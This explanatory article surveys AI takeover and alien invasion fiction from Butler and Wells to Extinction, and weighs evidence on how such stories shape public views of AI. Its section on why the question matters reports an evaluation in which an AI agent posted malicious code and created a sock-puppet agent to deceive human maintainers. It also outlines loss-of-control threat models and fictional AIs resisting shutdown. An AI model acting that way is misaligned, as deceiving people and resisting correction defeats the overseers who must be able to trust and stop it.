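# Science-fiction stories of AI takeover and alien invasion, and their effect on what the public expects of AI

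## What are takeover and invasion stories, and how could they affect what people expect of AI?

Takeover stories and invasion stories are long-running kinds of science fiction in which something that is not human threatens to defeat humanity. In a takeover story, machines or artificial beings overthrow, replace or rule humans. Probably the most familiar example is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war and then sends robots to hunt the survivors. In an invasion story, outsiders, usually aliens, attack the Earth to conquer it. In *Independence Day* (1996), for example, enormous ships appear over the world's cities and begin destroying them.

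*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the English-language research on AI and robots in fiction, found that science fiction gives people shared references for thinking about AI, but that its effect on them is not linear and depends heavily on context. This finding is less clear-cut than the view of many scientists, who believe that frightening stories about takeover and invasion turn the public against new technology, though they accept that fiction may inspire engineers. Some scholars covered in the review find the stories useful even when they get the technology wrong, because they give people a way into an abstract subject.

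### AI takeover and loss of control

In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than people come to hold decisive power over the world. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who said in Toronto in November 2026 that in a takeover, AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots" in the sense that humans do today. He said that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as little success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense does not require robots, a war or any hatred of people.

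Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. It can be much smaller than a takeover. For example, a company would have lost control of its AI program if the program copied itself onto other people's computers and the company could not find the copies and switch them off, even if the program had not taken power over anyone.

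Official definitions of loss of control overlap but are not identical. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. Its definition covers AI systems actively undermining the controls on them, people passively ceding control, and AI systems gradually accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence.

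Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions of loss of control and found no agreement on whether the loss must be permanent or how intelligent the AI would have to be. They proposed a scale with three levels. "Deviations" do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and costly but possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction. A person who tells a pollster that she worries about "losing control of AI" could mean any point on that scale, and films are one of the things that might influence which.

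### Why the question matters now

For most of the time people have been telling these stories, no machine could have done anything like what they describe. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step jobs without a person directing each step, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The Singapore Consensus, published in August 2026, describes agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. It also reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", which is close to the language of an invasion story.

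Christiano gave his warning at the Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He heads the Alignment Research Center, and *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) lists his earlier posts as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and leader of alignment work (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, whose board he has recently joined. He told the Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If development continued as fast as possible, he thought the odds were "something like a coin flip". He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). These are one expert's judgements, and other experts find such scenarios implausible.

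He also told a true story, which Field (2026) retells in *'Sock puppets'*. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. To get past the human maintainers, the agent created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and helped persuade them that the request was reasonable. Newspaper readers in 2026 can therefore base their fears on real events, which makes Hollywood's influence harder to isolate.

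Many people first met the idea of an AI takeover in films, though nobody seems to have counted how many, and the evidence is indirect. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, a study of how people picture AI, starts from the observation that most people come across AI daily in popular culture. It cites a Polish survey in which people asked to think of examples of AI most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer or a self-driving car. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports on a focus group about medical AI in which one participant recalled having "probably picked it up first from movies like Arnold Schwarzenegger".

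### Four effects a story might have

A story might change what people think is likely, what they can imagine, how they feel about AI, or which policies they support. People who argue about science fiction's influence do not always specify which of these effects they mean, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

These stories could make an AI takeover seem more likely or less likely. A viewer who has seen a dozen machine revolts on screen may judge a real one more probable because examples come to mind easily. But fiction could instead make the public less afraid. The participant who had learned of AI from Schwarzenegger's films also said that they made it seem "a fantasy world". Someone who thinks of AI takeover as fantasy, like time travel, may dismiss a warning like Christiano's without listening to it.

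Stories can also affect what people are able to imagine, apart from what they think is likely. The fullest discussion of this is in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. Participants noted that film and television need bodies on the screen, and that giving a machine mind a human shape is the easiest way to put it into a human drama. A viewer may think a takeover very unlikely and still picture metal soldiers whenever the subject comes up. If she can picture only soldiers, she may not recognise a loss of control in which officials and managers hand over one decision after another. But participants also credited stories with bringing alternative futures to light so that people could debate them.

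Pintér cites the scholar Robert Geraci, who argues that intelligent machines in fiction provoke dread and fascination together, and appear as both a threat and a promise of salvation. Which feeling is stronger seems to depend largely on control. An analysis presented at the Royal Society's workshops, based on a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. Members of the public who had discussed machine learning with scientists in an earlier Royal Society project also raised concerns about control.

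Takeover and invasion stories would have their largest practical effect if they changed whether people want governments to fund AI, regulate it or stop it. The Royal Society warned that exaggerated hopes and fears could misinform debate and so affect research funding and regulation, but this was a well-informed group's judgement, not a measurement. People who feel the same way about AI may also support different policies. If the same film frightens two people equally, one may conclude that nobody should build such machines, and the other that her country should build them before its enemies do.

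There is also reason to be suspicious of the claim that science fiction misleads the public. Jenny Kitzinger, a media researcher whose 2010 work Pintér summarises, interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied documents and media coverage. She concluded that science fiction often serves as an alibi for a technology's developers, who can blame films for the public's worries instead of answering them. Yet nobody has established how the films affect opinion, or even whether audiences accept what they see in them. Films may still mislead people, but Kitzinger's argument means that how often experts say so is poor evidence that it is true.

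### Frames, priming and absorption

Researchers have several ideas about how a story could produce such effects. One is the frame, a central idea that shapes what people think an issue is about and how they judge it. Research on AI repeatedly discusses two frames. The Pandora's box frame presents a technology as something that will escape control and do great harm, as in a news report on new software with a headline about whether scientists have "created a monster". The social progress frame presents a technology as a means of solving problems and improving life, as in a report on the same software that opens with a patient whose tumour it found early. Both reports may be accurate, but they draw the reader's attention to different considerations. A takeover story in effect uses the Pandora's box frame throughout.

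Priming is quicker and shallower, and means bringing a subject to mind just before a question to see whether the answer changes. An interviewer might ask half of her respondents to name a film about robots before asking everyone how dangerous AI is. If that half give gloomier answers, the film has affected what they were thinking about when they answered, but they may well give their usual answer again a week later.

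Psychologists use the term "narrative transportation" for being so absorbed in a story that one notices little else. The theory is that people in this state question what they are watching less, and so are more likely to accept the plot's assumptions. A viewer who is desperate for the heroine to escape a robot, for example, does not stop to ask how the robot is powered. The theory predicts that a gripping film should influence viewers more than a dull one with the same message, and that knowing the film is fiction may not reduce this effect much.

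### What counts as evidence

In March 2020, researchers at the University of Delaware looked for an effect in the simplest way, by asking a nationally representative sample of 1,900 American adults what they watched and what they thought of AI. Watching science fiction was associated with support for AI, the opposite of what one would expect if films spread fear of it.

It is unclear, however, whether science fiction makes people like AI. The films may have won viewers over, but people who already like technology may also choose to watch films about it. A third factor may also explain both the viewing and the support. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, remarked that people who talk to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are especially supportive of AI, and a general love of gadgets could easily lead someone to buy a smart speaker, watch the films and support AI research. Analysts can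 reduce the problem of such shared causes by comparing viewers with non-viewers of the same age, education and so on, but only for characteristics that the survey measured.

The absence of a correlation can also be misleading. If anxious people avoid frightening films, but the films make those who watch them somewhat more anxious, the two tendencies could cancel out. A single survey would then show no link between viewing and anxiety, even though the films were having an effect.

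Researchers can also learn the order of events from a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. In an invented example, support for AI rises over a year from 60% to 66% among science fiction viewers and from 50% to 51% among non-viewers. The ten-point gap at the start cannot be the result of anything people watched during that year, but the viewers' extra gain of five points might be. Because researchers are comparing changes rather than starting points, they can set aside the simplest version of the objection that opinion came first. They still cannot be sure of the cause, since viewers may also have read more technology news or started using AI at work, and either could have changed their opinions.

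Only a randomised experiment deals with that difficulty directly. The researcher randomly assigns participants to watch either a takeover story or a film about an unrelated subject, such as gardening. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, fondness for gadgets and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the film caused the difference.

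Experiments do not closely reproduce how people ordinarily encounter these stories. Participants see one film or read one article, usually because they were asked to, and answer questions soon afterwards, so it is hard to tell a lasting change of mind from priming, the brief influence of what they have just seen or read. A modest result is also hard to interpret, because an experimenter can withhold a takeover story from the comparison group but cannot find many adults who have never come across one. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev tested a hopeful "social progress" frame and a fearful "Pandora's box" frame, and found that combining them produced stronger positive emotions about AI. Neither frame had any other discernible effect on what participants felt or thought. But when participants wrote about AI in their own words, their answers suggested that killer robots and threatening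 computers from popular entertainment already underlay their understanding of it.

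## How did stories of machine revolt and alien invasion develop?

Stories of killer robots are far older than film. In Greek legend, a bronze giant called Talos patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates and invaders. The Royal Society counts him as the first killer robot. Medieval Europeans told of scholars, Roger Bacon among them, who made a bronze head that could answer any question. Those tales ended with a mishap and the destruction of the head, and their moral was that mortals should not make minds. Talos and the bronze head were each one of a kind, so their stories did not raise the fear that such creations would replace humanity. That fear appears in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel Frankenstein, in which Victor Frankenstein tears up the half-finished mate he has promised his creature because he fears the pair would breed "a race of devils" and endanger the human species.

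### Two stories out of Darwin

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) suggested how that fear could come true. If better-adapted species replace the rest, something might one day replace humans. The best-known early takeover and invasion stories both start from this idea.

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) began as an article called "Darwin among the Machines", which he wrote in the back country of New Zealand and published in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. In the novel, a traveller crosses a mountain range into a country with hardly any machinery, where the authorities take away his watch. He learns that a professor there once wrote a treatise on the future of machines. The professor reasoned that animal life had produced minds even though a mollusc has little consciousness, so we can't conclude from a steam engine's lack of consciousness that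 its descendants will lack it too. He added that machines had advanced further in a thousand years than animals had in millions.

The professor in Butler's *Erewhon* expects machines to gain power because people cannot live without them, and so spend more and more of their lives tending them. He writes that the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The machines have no motives and attack nobody. A rival writer answers that machines are only extra limbs, and that a man digging with a spade simply has a longer forearm. The rival loses the argument, and after a civil war the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reach by haggling. The humans win, but only by acting early and giving up most of what they had made. It is hard to tell how serious Butler was, but Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited the novel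 in 1951 when he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

H. G. Wells had studied biology under Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley. In his novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians land in Surrey in metal cylinders, climb into three-legged fighting machines and rout the British army with a heat ray and a poisonous black smoke. They invade to survive, because Mars is cooling and Earth is warm and full of what they regard as inferior animals, whose blood they drink. Human weapons achieve almost nothing against them, but after they have emptied London, they are all killed by Earth's bacteria, to which they have no resistance.

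Wells dedicated the novel to his brother Frank, whom he credited with the idea. Critics usually read it as colonial conquest in reverse, and its opening supports this reading. Before the first cylinder lands, the narrator asks readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, and reminds them that European settlers had "swept out of existence" the people of Tasmania within fifty years. Wells's first British readers lived at the centre of the largest empire in the world, and he put them in the position of the people it had conquered. The Martians want the land, do not think of the inhabitants as equals, and have weapons that nobody can match. A soldier tells the narrator that it "never was a war, any more than there's war between man and ants."

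The ending of *The War of the Worlds* also reverses colonial history, because disease kills the invaders, whereas in the Americas and Australia it had mostly killed the invaded. Wells condemns the cruelty of conquest but keeps the ranking of peoples that conquerors used to excuse it, calling the Tasmanians an inferior race in the same passage that mourns them. He also wrongly says they were wiped out. Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, and their descendants live on the island today. Some readers have looked for a colonial source for Butler's machines too, because he was living among settlers who were displacing the Māori, but that is little more than a guess.

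### Servants that revolt

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota* (forced labour), and the plot that most people now associate with it. A company on a remote island manufactures artificial workers and sells them worldwide, first as labourers and then as soldiers. These robots are biological rather than metal, as Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. A visitor to the island pities them and urges one of the company's scientists to make them more like people. He changes some of them, and these robots learn to resent their position. In a proclamation, they order robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories and railways, and then return to work.

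The robots succeed and spare only one man, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. The visitor has already burned the formula for making robots, so the robots also face extinction, until two of them fall in love and the builder sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek puts much of the blame on the humans, who made the robots for profit, armed them, and stopped having children once they had nothing left to do.

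Other writers imagined machines taking control without a massacre. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in underground cells and depend for everything on one vast machine, which they come to worship before it breaks down. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They follow these orders so strictly that they forbid any activity with the slightest risk and operate on the brains of people who are unhappy about it.

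Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which creations turned on their creators, and he called the habit of thought behind them the "Frankenstein complex". From the 1940s he gave his fictional robots Three Laws: they may not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders that do not break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless one of the other laws forbids it. Many of his plots are about the odd things robots do while following these rules.

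### Computers in command

By the late 1960s governments and large companies had computers, and film-makers began to portray the machine as a voice from a console. The most famous example is HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL reports a fault that does not exist, then lip-reads two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it. It kills one of them outside the ship and cuts the life support of three more who are in hibernation. The surviving astronaut gets back inside and disconnects HAL module by module. The film leaves HAL's motive open, but in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL breaks down because it must both report accurately to the crew and hide the purpose of the mission from them. *2001* is a takeover story on a very small scale, since HAL tries to seize only one ship.

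In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer built to prevent war takes over the world. The American government gives the computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain to keep enemies from tampering with it, which also locks out the Americans. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a line to it. When the two governments cut the line, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Scientists then try to disarm the warheads in secret, and Colossus sets off two of them in their silos. It prevents war by threatening to kill anyone who disobeys. At the end, Colossus promises an age of plenty under its rule, and its designer, Forbin, swears that he will never accept it.

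In *WarGames* (1983) a military computer also comes close to starting a nuclear war, but learns in time that nobody can win one. Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator* (1984), does start one, because it has decided that all people are a threat to it, not just those on the other side. By 2029 the survivors, led by John Connor, have almost beaten it, so it sends a robot covered in living skin back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother before she can have him. She crushes the robot in a factory press, but the war is still to come. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet attacked to save itself after its operators, frightened by how fast it was learning, tried to switch it off.

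*The Matrix* (1999) begins after machines have defeated humanity. People had blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines turned to human bodies for energy. They grow people in pods, harvest their heat and electricity, and occupy their minds with a simulation of life in the 1990s. A programmer called Neo learns the truth, joins a band of rebels and discovers that he can bend the rules of the simulation. Unlike most takeover stories, which end with one side's outright defeat, the trilogy ends in 2003 with a truce, under which the machines agree to release the people who want to leave.

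### Invasion on the screen

Adaptations of Wells's *The War of the Worlds* moved the Martian invasion to the United States. Orson Welles set his 1938 radio version in New Jersey, and the 1953 film is set in California, where an atomic bomb is as ineffective against the Martians as artillery was in the novel. In both that film and Steven Spielberg's 2005 version, the invaders die of germs, as in the novel. Neither film keeps the passage about Tasmania, and with the United States in Britain's place, the story becomes mostly about a surprise attack on innocent people. Spielberg's film keeps a trace of the colonial theme when a man hiding in a cellar insists that occupations always fail.

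*Independence Day* (1996) follows the outline of Wells's *The War of the Worlds* but changes the ending. The aliens move from world to world like locusts, using up each one's resources, and have no use for the Earth's people. Human weapons cannot get through their shields until an engineer infects their mothership with a computer virus. The virus replaces the bacteria that kill the Martians in Wells's novel, so people bring about their own rescue, on the Fourth of July.

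In *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), the invaders take over a Californian town without a battle. Giant seed pods grow copies of the residents, and the copies replace them while they sleep. The copies have the originals' memories but not their feelings, and they want only to survive and spread. The film ends just as the authorities begin to believe the doctor who has been trying to warn them.

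Friendly aliens are about as familiar on screen as hostile ones, from *E.T.* (1982) to *Arrival* (2016). Their visits still frighten governments in these films, which tend to respond as if to an invasion.

### Where the two lines meet

People could have chosen not to build the machine that revolts against them, but they have no say in whether aliens invade. Several writers have combined the two threats, generally by having the aliens send a machine or the plans for one.

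*The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) was an early film to combine alien visitors with rule by machines. A visitor, Klaatu, lands in Washington with a robot, Gort, and explains that the planets he represents have created a police force of such robots. They gave the robots absolute power to punish aggression and cannot take it back. Klaatu's people thus chose an AI takeover freely. He invites Earth to join them and warns that it will be destroyed if humans carry their wars into space.

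In *Forbidden Planet* (1956), a scientist builds the harmless Robby the Robot from designs in the computer of an extinct alien race, the Krell, according to the Science Fiction Filmsite. Robby cooks, drives and carries things, and short-circuits when someone orders him to hurt a person. The danger in the film is a much larger Krell machine, which gives physical form to its user's unconscious rages.

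In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot, a new radio telescope picks up a signal from the direction of the Andromeda galaxy. The scientist John Fleming realises that it contains plans for a computer and a program to run on it. The British government builds the computer, but the plans are a trap. The computer asks questions about life on Earth and then gives instructions for making a living creature. The computer kills a member of staff, and the scientists follow its instructions to grow a copy of her, whom they name Andromeda. She acts as the computer's link to people.

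Ministers value the machine's work on missile defence, and a trading company values its biochemistry. Fleming thinks the senders mean to take over the planet without travelling to it. The aliens never appear, and their invasion would have consisted entirely of people accepting useful technology they did not understand. The humans win when Fleming wrecks the computer with an axe and burns the message, though most of those in charge had wanted to keep the machine running.

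The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek* in 1989, combine the two kinds of story. They are captured members of many species, fitted with machine parts and joined to one collective mind. They want to perfect themselves by absorbing the biology and technology of everyone they meet. In a two-part story of 1990, they capture a starship captain, Jean-Luc Picard, and use his knowledge to destroy much of the fleet defending Earth. His crew rescue him, and the android Data saves humanity by using Picard's link with the collective to put the Borg to sleep.

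*Battlestar Galactica* shows how easily an invasion story can become a story of machine revolt. In the 1978 series, the robot Cylons who attack humanity are the soldiers of a long-dead race of alien reptiles. The 2003 remake keeps the surprise attack from space but makes the Cylons former servants whom humans built. *Extinction* (2018) also relies on the resemblance between an invasion and a revolt.

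### Takeover and invasion stories since 2023

ChatGPT made AI a household subject in late 2022, which gave studios good reason to return to it, although writers had already begun some of the films that followed. The villain of the two *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025 is a program called the Entity. *Atlas* (2024) combines machine revolt with invasion from space. A robot called Harlan leads an uprising that kills millions, escapes to another planet and prepares to come back and wipe out most of humanity, which he thinks will otherwise destroy itself and the Earth. An analyst who hates AI defeats him, but only after she learns to trust the AI in her own armoured suit.

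*M3GAN 2.0* (2025) has the same arrangement. The murderous doll of the first film returns to stop a military android built from her stolen design. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), a man from the future recruits the customers of a Los Angeles diner to help him stop a rogue AI before it exists. The AI in *Mercy* (2026) is a judge rather than a rebel, and Los Angeles has given it the power to try murder suspects and execute them. A detective who championed the system has ninety minutes to persuade it that he did not kill his wife, and it ends up helping him find the real culprit.

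Conventional invasions continued in Apple's series *Invasion*, which returned in 2023 and 2025. The more inventive stories of these years gave the aliens an interest in information. In Netflix's *3 Body Problem* (2024), based on the novels of the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, a scientist who has despaired of humanity answers a message from a dying world and invites its people to come. Their fleet will take four hundred years to arrive, and they worry that human science will overtake theirs in the meantime, so they send ahead proton-sized computers that spy on everyone and spoil physicists' experiments. The aliens also use every screen on Earth to tell people that they are bugs, much as Wells's soldier had compared humans to ants. The first season ends with the fleet still on its way.

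The 2025 film adaptation of *The War of the Worlds* takes place on the computer screen of a government surveillance analyst. A secret American surveillance programme attracts aliens that feed on data, and malicious code destroys them.

*Pluribus*, which began on Apple's streaming service in November 2025, starts almost exactly like *A for Andromeda*. Astronomers receive a signal from space that contains a recipe, this time for a strand of RNA, the molecule that many viruses use to carry their genes. Scientists make it, and it escapes. It joins nearly everyone into one contented mind, though hundreds of millions die in the process. Only about a dozen people are immune. The joined will not willingly kill even an animal, and they give the immune whatever they ask for while looking for a way to convert them too. The first season does not reveal who sent the signal or why, and it ends with Carol,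 a furious novelist, still looking for a way to undo the joining.

### Machines that mean well

Many fictional machines never threaten anyone. R2-D2 and C-3PO of *Star Wars* (1977) are loyal companions, and Data, the *Star Trek* android who defeats the Borg, wants to be human. In *The Wild Robot* (2024), a shipwrecked robot brings up an orphaned gosling. The hero of the series *Murderbot* (2025) is a security android that hacks the device controlling it. It uses its freedom mainly to watch soap operas, whereas in most stories a machine that escaped control would start killing people.

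In a few stories, benign machines rule. The Royal Society singles out Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the fullest picture in fiction of a society run by benevolent AI. Vast AIs called "Minds" manage a civilisation without money or want, and its humans do as they please. This is a form of AI takeover, but most citizens seem to like it. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* also describes a range of roles for AI, from tools through helpers and companions to equal partners, with some machines pursuing goals of their own.

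### Hopes and the fears that go with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge have made the fullest attempt to classify these stories. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 largely Western works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear. The examples in the last column are additional illustrations.

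| Hope | Parallel fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | "Be Right Back" (2013), an episode of *Black Mirror*: a bereaved woman orders an android copy of her partner and finds that it is not him |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *WALL-E* (2008): robots do everything for the passengers of a spaceship, and its autopilot will not let them go home |
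| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which turns out to love hundreds of others as well |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | *Colossus*: a weapon that was to make America safe takes command of it |

In this scheme, a hope turns into its corresponding fear when people lose control of the machine, as when the owners of a missile system can no longer direct it. This helps to explain why so many takeover stories begin with a success. Čapek's company has abolished drudgery, and Colossus works better than its designers had hoped.

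Only one of the four fears is of an uprising. A great deal of gloomy fiction about AI, such as *Her*, contains no attacks by machines. Invasion stories fall outside the classification because it pairs each fear with a hope, and nobody hopes for anything from alien invaders. But Wells's novel has something in common with the last pair, dominance and uprising. It asked English readers, who enjoyed dominance over other peoples, to imagine being dominated themselves.

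Cave and Dihal, like the Royal Society, think such perceptions can affect how people develop, use and regulate AI, though a survey of stories is not enough by itself to show this.

### How many fictional machines are hostile?

Most of the people who have done counts did not find that most fictional machines want to kill us, though someone who knew only *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* would suppose so. Each of these counts covered something different.

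*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), a paper by robotics researchers in Tehran, lists 108 robots from 134 popular films and series. Of the 59 that play a servant or assistant, 49 stay loyal to their owners. That count leaves out robots classed as soldiers, such as the T-1000 of *Terminator 2*. Nearly all the works are in English, and the researchers regretted missing Japanese animation, where the balance may well differ. Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 films and franchises with sociable robots and found that most of the robots were either remarkably good company or violent, with good company slightly more common.

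*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in the data newsletter Stat Significant, reports a much larger count. It used a model trained to find films with an AI character among more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and classify that character as a friend or an enemy. AI was the villain about half the time, a share that had stayed the same for seventy years. The number of films with AI characters rose in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, until they made up nearly 15% of mainstream films. If both findings are right, audiences now see more AI characters of both kinds than their grandparents did.

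In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, the management scholars Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) collected synopses of 113 films about AI, 565 pages in all, and used a program to group passages that share vocabulary. They labelled the largest group "antagonist", with 27% of the text that the program could classify, and another "support", with 22%. These are shares of text, not of films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more. The labels also make the difference look more meaningful than it is, because the comparison is largely between two franchises. "Antagonist" passages are full of words such as "gun", "door" and "truck" and come mostly from the *Terminator* series, while "support" passages have "ship", "rebel" and "planet" and come mostly from *Star Wars*.

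In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) wanted difficult moral choices to test real AI models on. They had a language model list 824 works, most of them fiction, and recall moments when an AI or robot in them made an important decision. The fictional machines' decisions matched what human volunteers thought acceptable only 21.2% of the time.

This contradicts the other counts less than it seems to. A robot that behaves well for a whole film may never face a decision worth recording, whereas HAL faces one at the airlock. The volunteers also labelled answers to only 51 questions, and the scenes came from the model's memory, not from the works. For example, its version of Skynet launches the missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the films Skynet does so to protect itself.

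The counts suggest that friendly and hostile machines are about equally common, and that the hostile ones do more of what people remember. None of the counts weights works by audience size, so they don't show how often an ordinary viewer sees a machine turn on its makers.

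## What happens in Extinction, and why do some stories take the machines' side?

Ben Young's *Extinction*, which Netflix released in July 2018, is about artificial humans. It is unrelated to Miguel Ángel Vivas's 2015 horror film of the same name, which follows survivors of a zombie plague. Young's film would be hard to classify in a count of friendly and hostile machines, because its machines have driven humanity off the Earth but are also the family that the audience wants to survive.

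### The plot of *Extinction*

Peter, played by Michael Peña, is an engineer who lives in a future city with his wife Alice and their daughters, Hanna and Lucy. He has nightmares in which an unknown enemy attacks and kills everyone he knows. Alice takes them for a sign of mental illness, and he reluctantly goes to a clinic. There he meets a patient with the same visions, who tells him the treatment would only suppress them. Peter decides the visions are a warning.

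That night spaceships open fire on the city, and soldiers in strange armour go through the buildings killing people. One of them breaks into the family's flat, finds Lucy under a table and stops to look at her, which gives her parents time to overpower him. Peter takes his rifle and leads the family towards the factory where he works. On the way an explosion injures Alice, and the soldier catches up with them by following the rifle's homing signal. Peter demands to know why he is there. The soldier takes off his helmet and turns out to be a young man called Miles.

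Peter makes Miles carry Alice to the factory, where Peter's boss, David, reveals that he has expected this invasion for years. A medic can't help Alice, but Miles can because he knows that she is a synthetic, the film's word for an artificial human, and needs a new source of power. Peter cuts open his own chest to supply it and finds that he is a synthetic too. Miles runs a cable between them, and Peter passes out and learns that his nightmares were memories.

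Before the war, humans used synthetics, who looked exactly like them, for menial work. Peter and Alice, both synthetics, were cleaners, and in one flashback Alice's employer calls her a "stupid synth". As fear of a revolt grew, the military attacked the unarmed synthetics, who fought back and won. The surviving humans fled to Mars, where they have lived for fifty years. During the fighting, Peter and Alice found Hanna and Lucy, who are also synthetics.

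Most of the victors then erased their own memories and lived as humans, partly out of guilt and partly to avoid living in dread of the humans' return. David and a few others kept their memories to prepare for it. Refinery29 (2018) says a company called Whole Life erased the memories, while Inverse's *We Need to Talk About 'Extinction's Mind-Blowing Twist Ending* describes the erasure as voluntary. Both may be right, if the synthetics asked the company to do it.

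Miles tells Peter that, in the humans' version of the war, the synthetics tried to wipe them out. Miles had expected to find monsters, but after seeing Lucy he decided he could not kill anyone. He lets the family go, and they escape by train with other synthetics. Peter hopes both sides may have a future if others can see that they are "not that different".

### How the film reverses the invasion

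Young hides all this for about an hour of the 95-minute film. According to CBR, the trailers advertised a run-of-the-mill alien invasion. The camera never stays on the invading soldiers for long, and they make chirping noises. Young said in Kleinman's *Why 'Extinction' Feels Familiar and Different All at the Same Time* that his team looked at insects and old human fashions when designing the invaders. The costumes had to look alien at first and make sense later as worn-out human equipment. Peña told Inverse that he deliberately played Peter as confused and low in energy, knowing that some viewers would find him boring until they learned the reason.

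When Miles takes off his helmet, most of what the viewer has seen changes its meaning. He has come from Mars, like the invaders in Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, but his people used to live on Earth, and the people hiding from him took it from them. The AI takeover is complete, since synthetics rule the Earth and no humans are left on it. Young puts his viewers in the position of the machines, just as Wells put his British readers in the position of the colonised. Viewers might well have wanted the invaders to win if they had known all this from the first scene, but by the time they find out, they have spent an hour worrying about Peter's children.

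Few critics thought the film made good use of this idea. Rotten Tomatoes counts 32% of 25 reviews of *Extinction* as positive, and the audience score is 47%. The Irish Times reviewer thought the film was a feeble invasion story for nearly an hour, with cheap costumes and unconvincing sets, until a surprise in the third act turned it into something better.

Some viewers stopped watching before the twist. One wrote on Rotten Tomatoes in November 2026 that they had switched the film off after 26 minutes, and another gave up halfway. As far as either knew, the film was about aliens, and the site's synopsis still attributes the attack to "extraterrestrials". One viewer who evidently knew the twist asked, "in what world would AI creations be preferable to God created human beings?" Nobody appears to have studied the film's effect on audiences, so comments like these are nearly the only evidence.

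### Other stories on the machines' side

*The Second Renaissance*, a two-part cartoon in the 2003 collection *The Animatrix*, gives the history behind *The Matrix*. In 2090 an owner threatens his household android, B1-66ER, and it kills him. It tells a court that it did not want to die, but it loses the case and is destroyed. Robots and their human supporters protest, and governments respond by destroying millions of robots. The survivors found a country in the desert, Zero One, whose industry outcompetes everyone else's. They apply to join the United Nations, which rejects them, blockades them and then attacks them with nuclear weapons. The machines declare war on humanity only after this attack.

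*The Matrix* mentioned that people blackened the sky. The cartoon adds that the machines had first asked for a seat at the United Nations. It does not make the machines innocent, however. When the last human leaders surrender, the machines' envoy signs the treaty and then sets off a bomb that destroys New York.

In the 2003 version of *Battlestar Galactica*, the robot Cylons kill billions of people in a surprise nuclear attack and leave about 50,000 alive, so the audience starts firmly on the human side. But King and Hutnyk, who use Marx to interpret the series, point out that the Cylons used to serve their makers, who had tried to restrict the machines' autonomy and rights. Some Cylons now look human, and a few believe they are human. One of these, the pilot Sharon Valerii, shoots her commander. Midkiff observes in *Cylons, Dolls, and Hosts* that the story depends on who is secretly a Cylon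 and when the audience finds out. *Extinction* uses the same device, but on nearly its whole cast at once.

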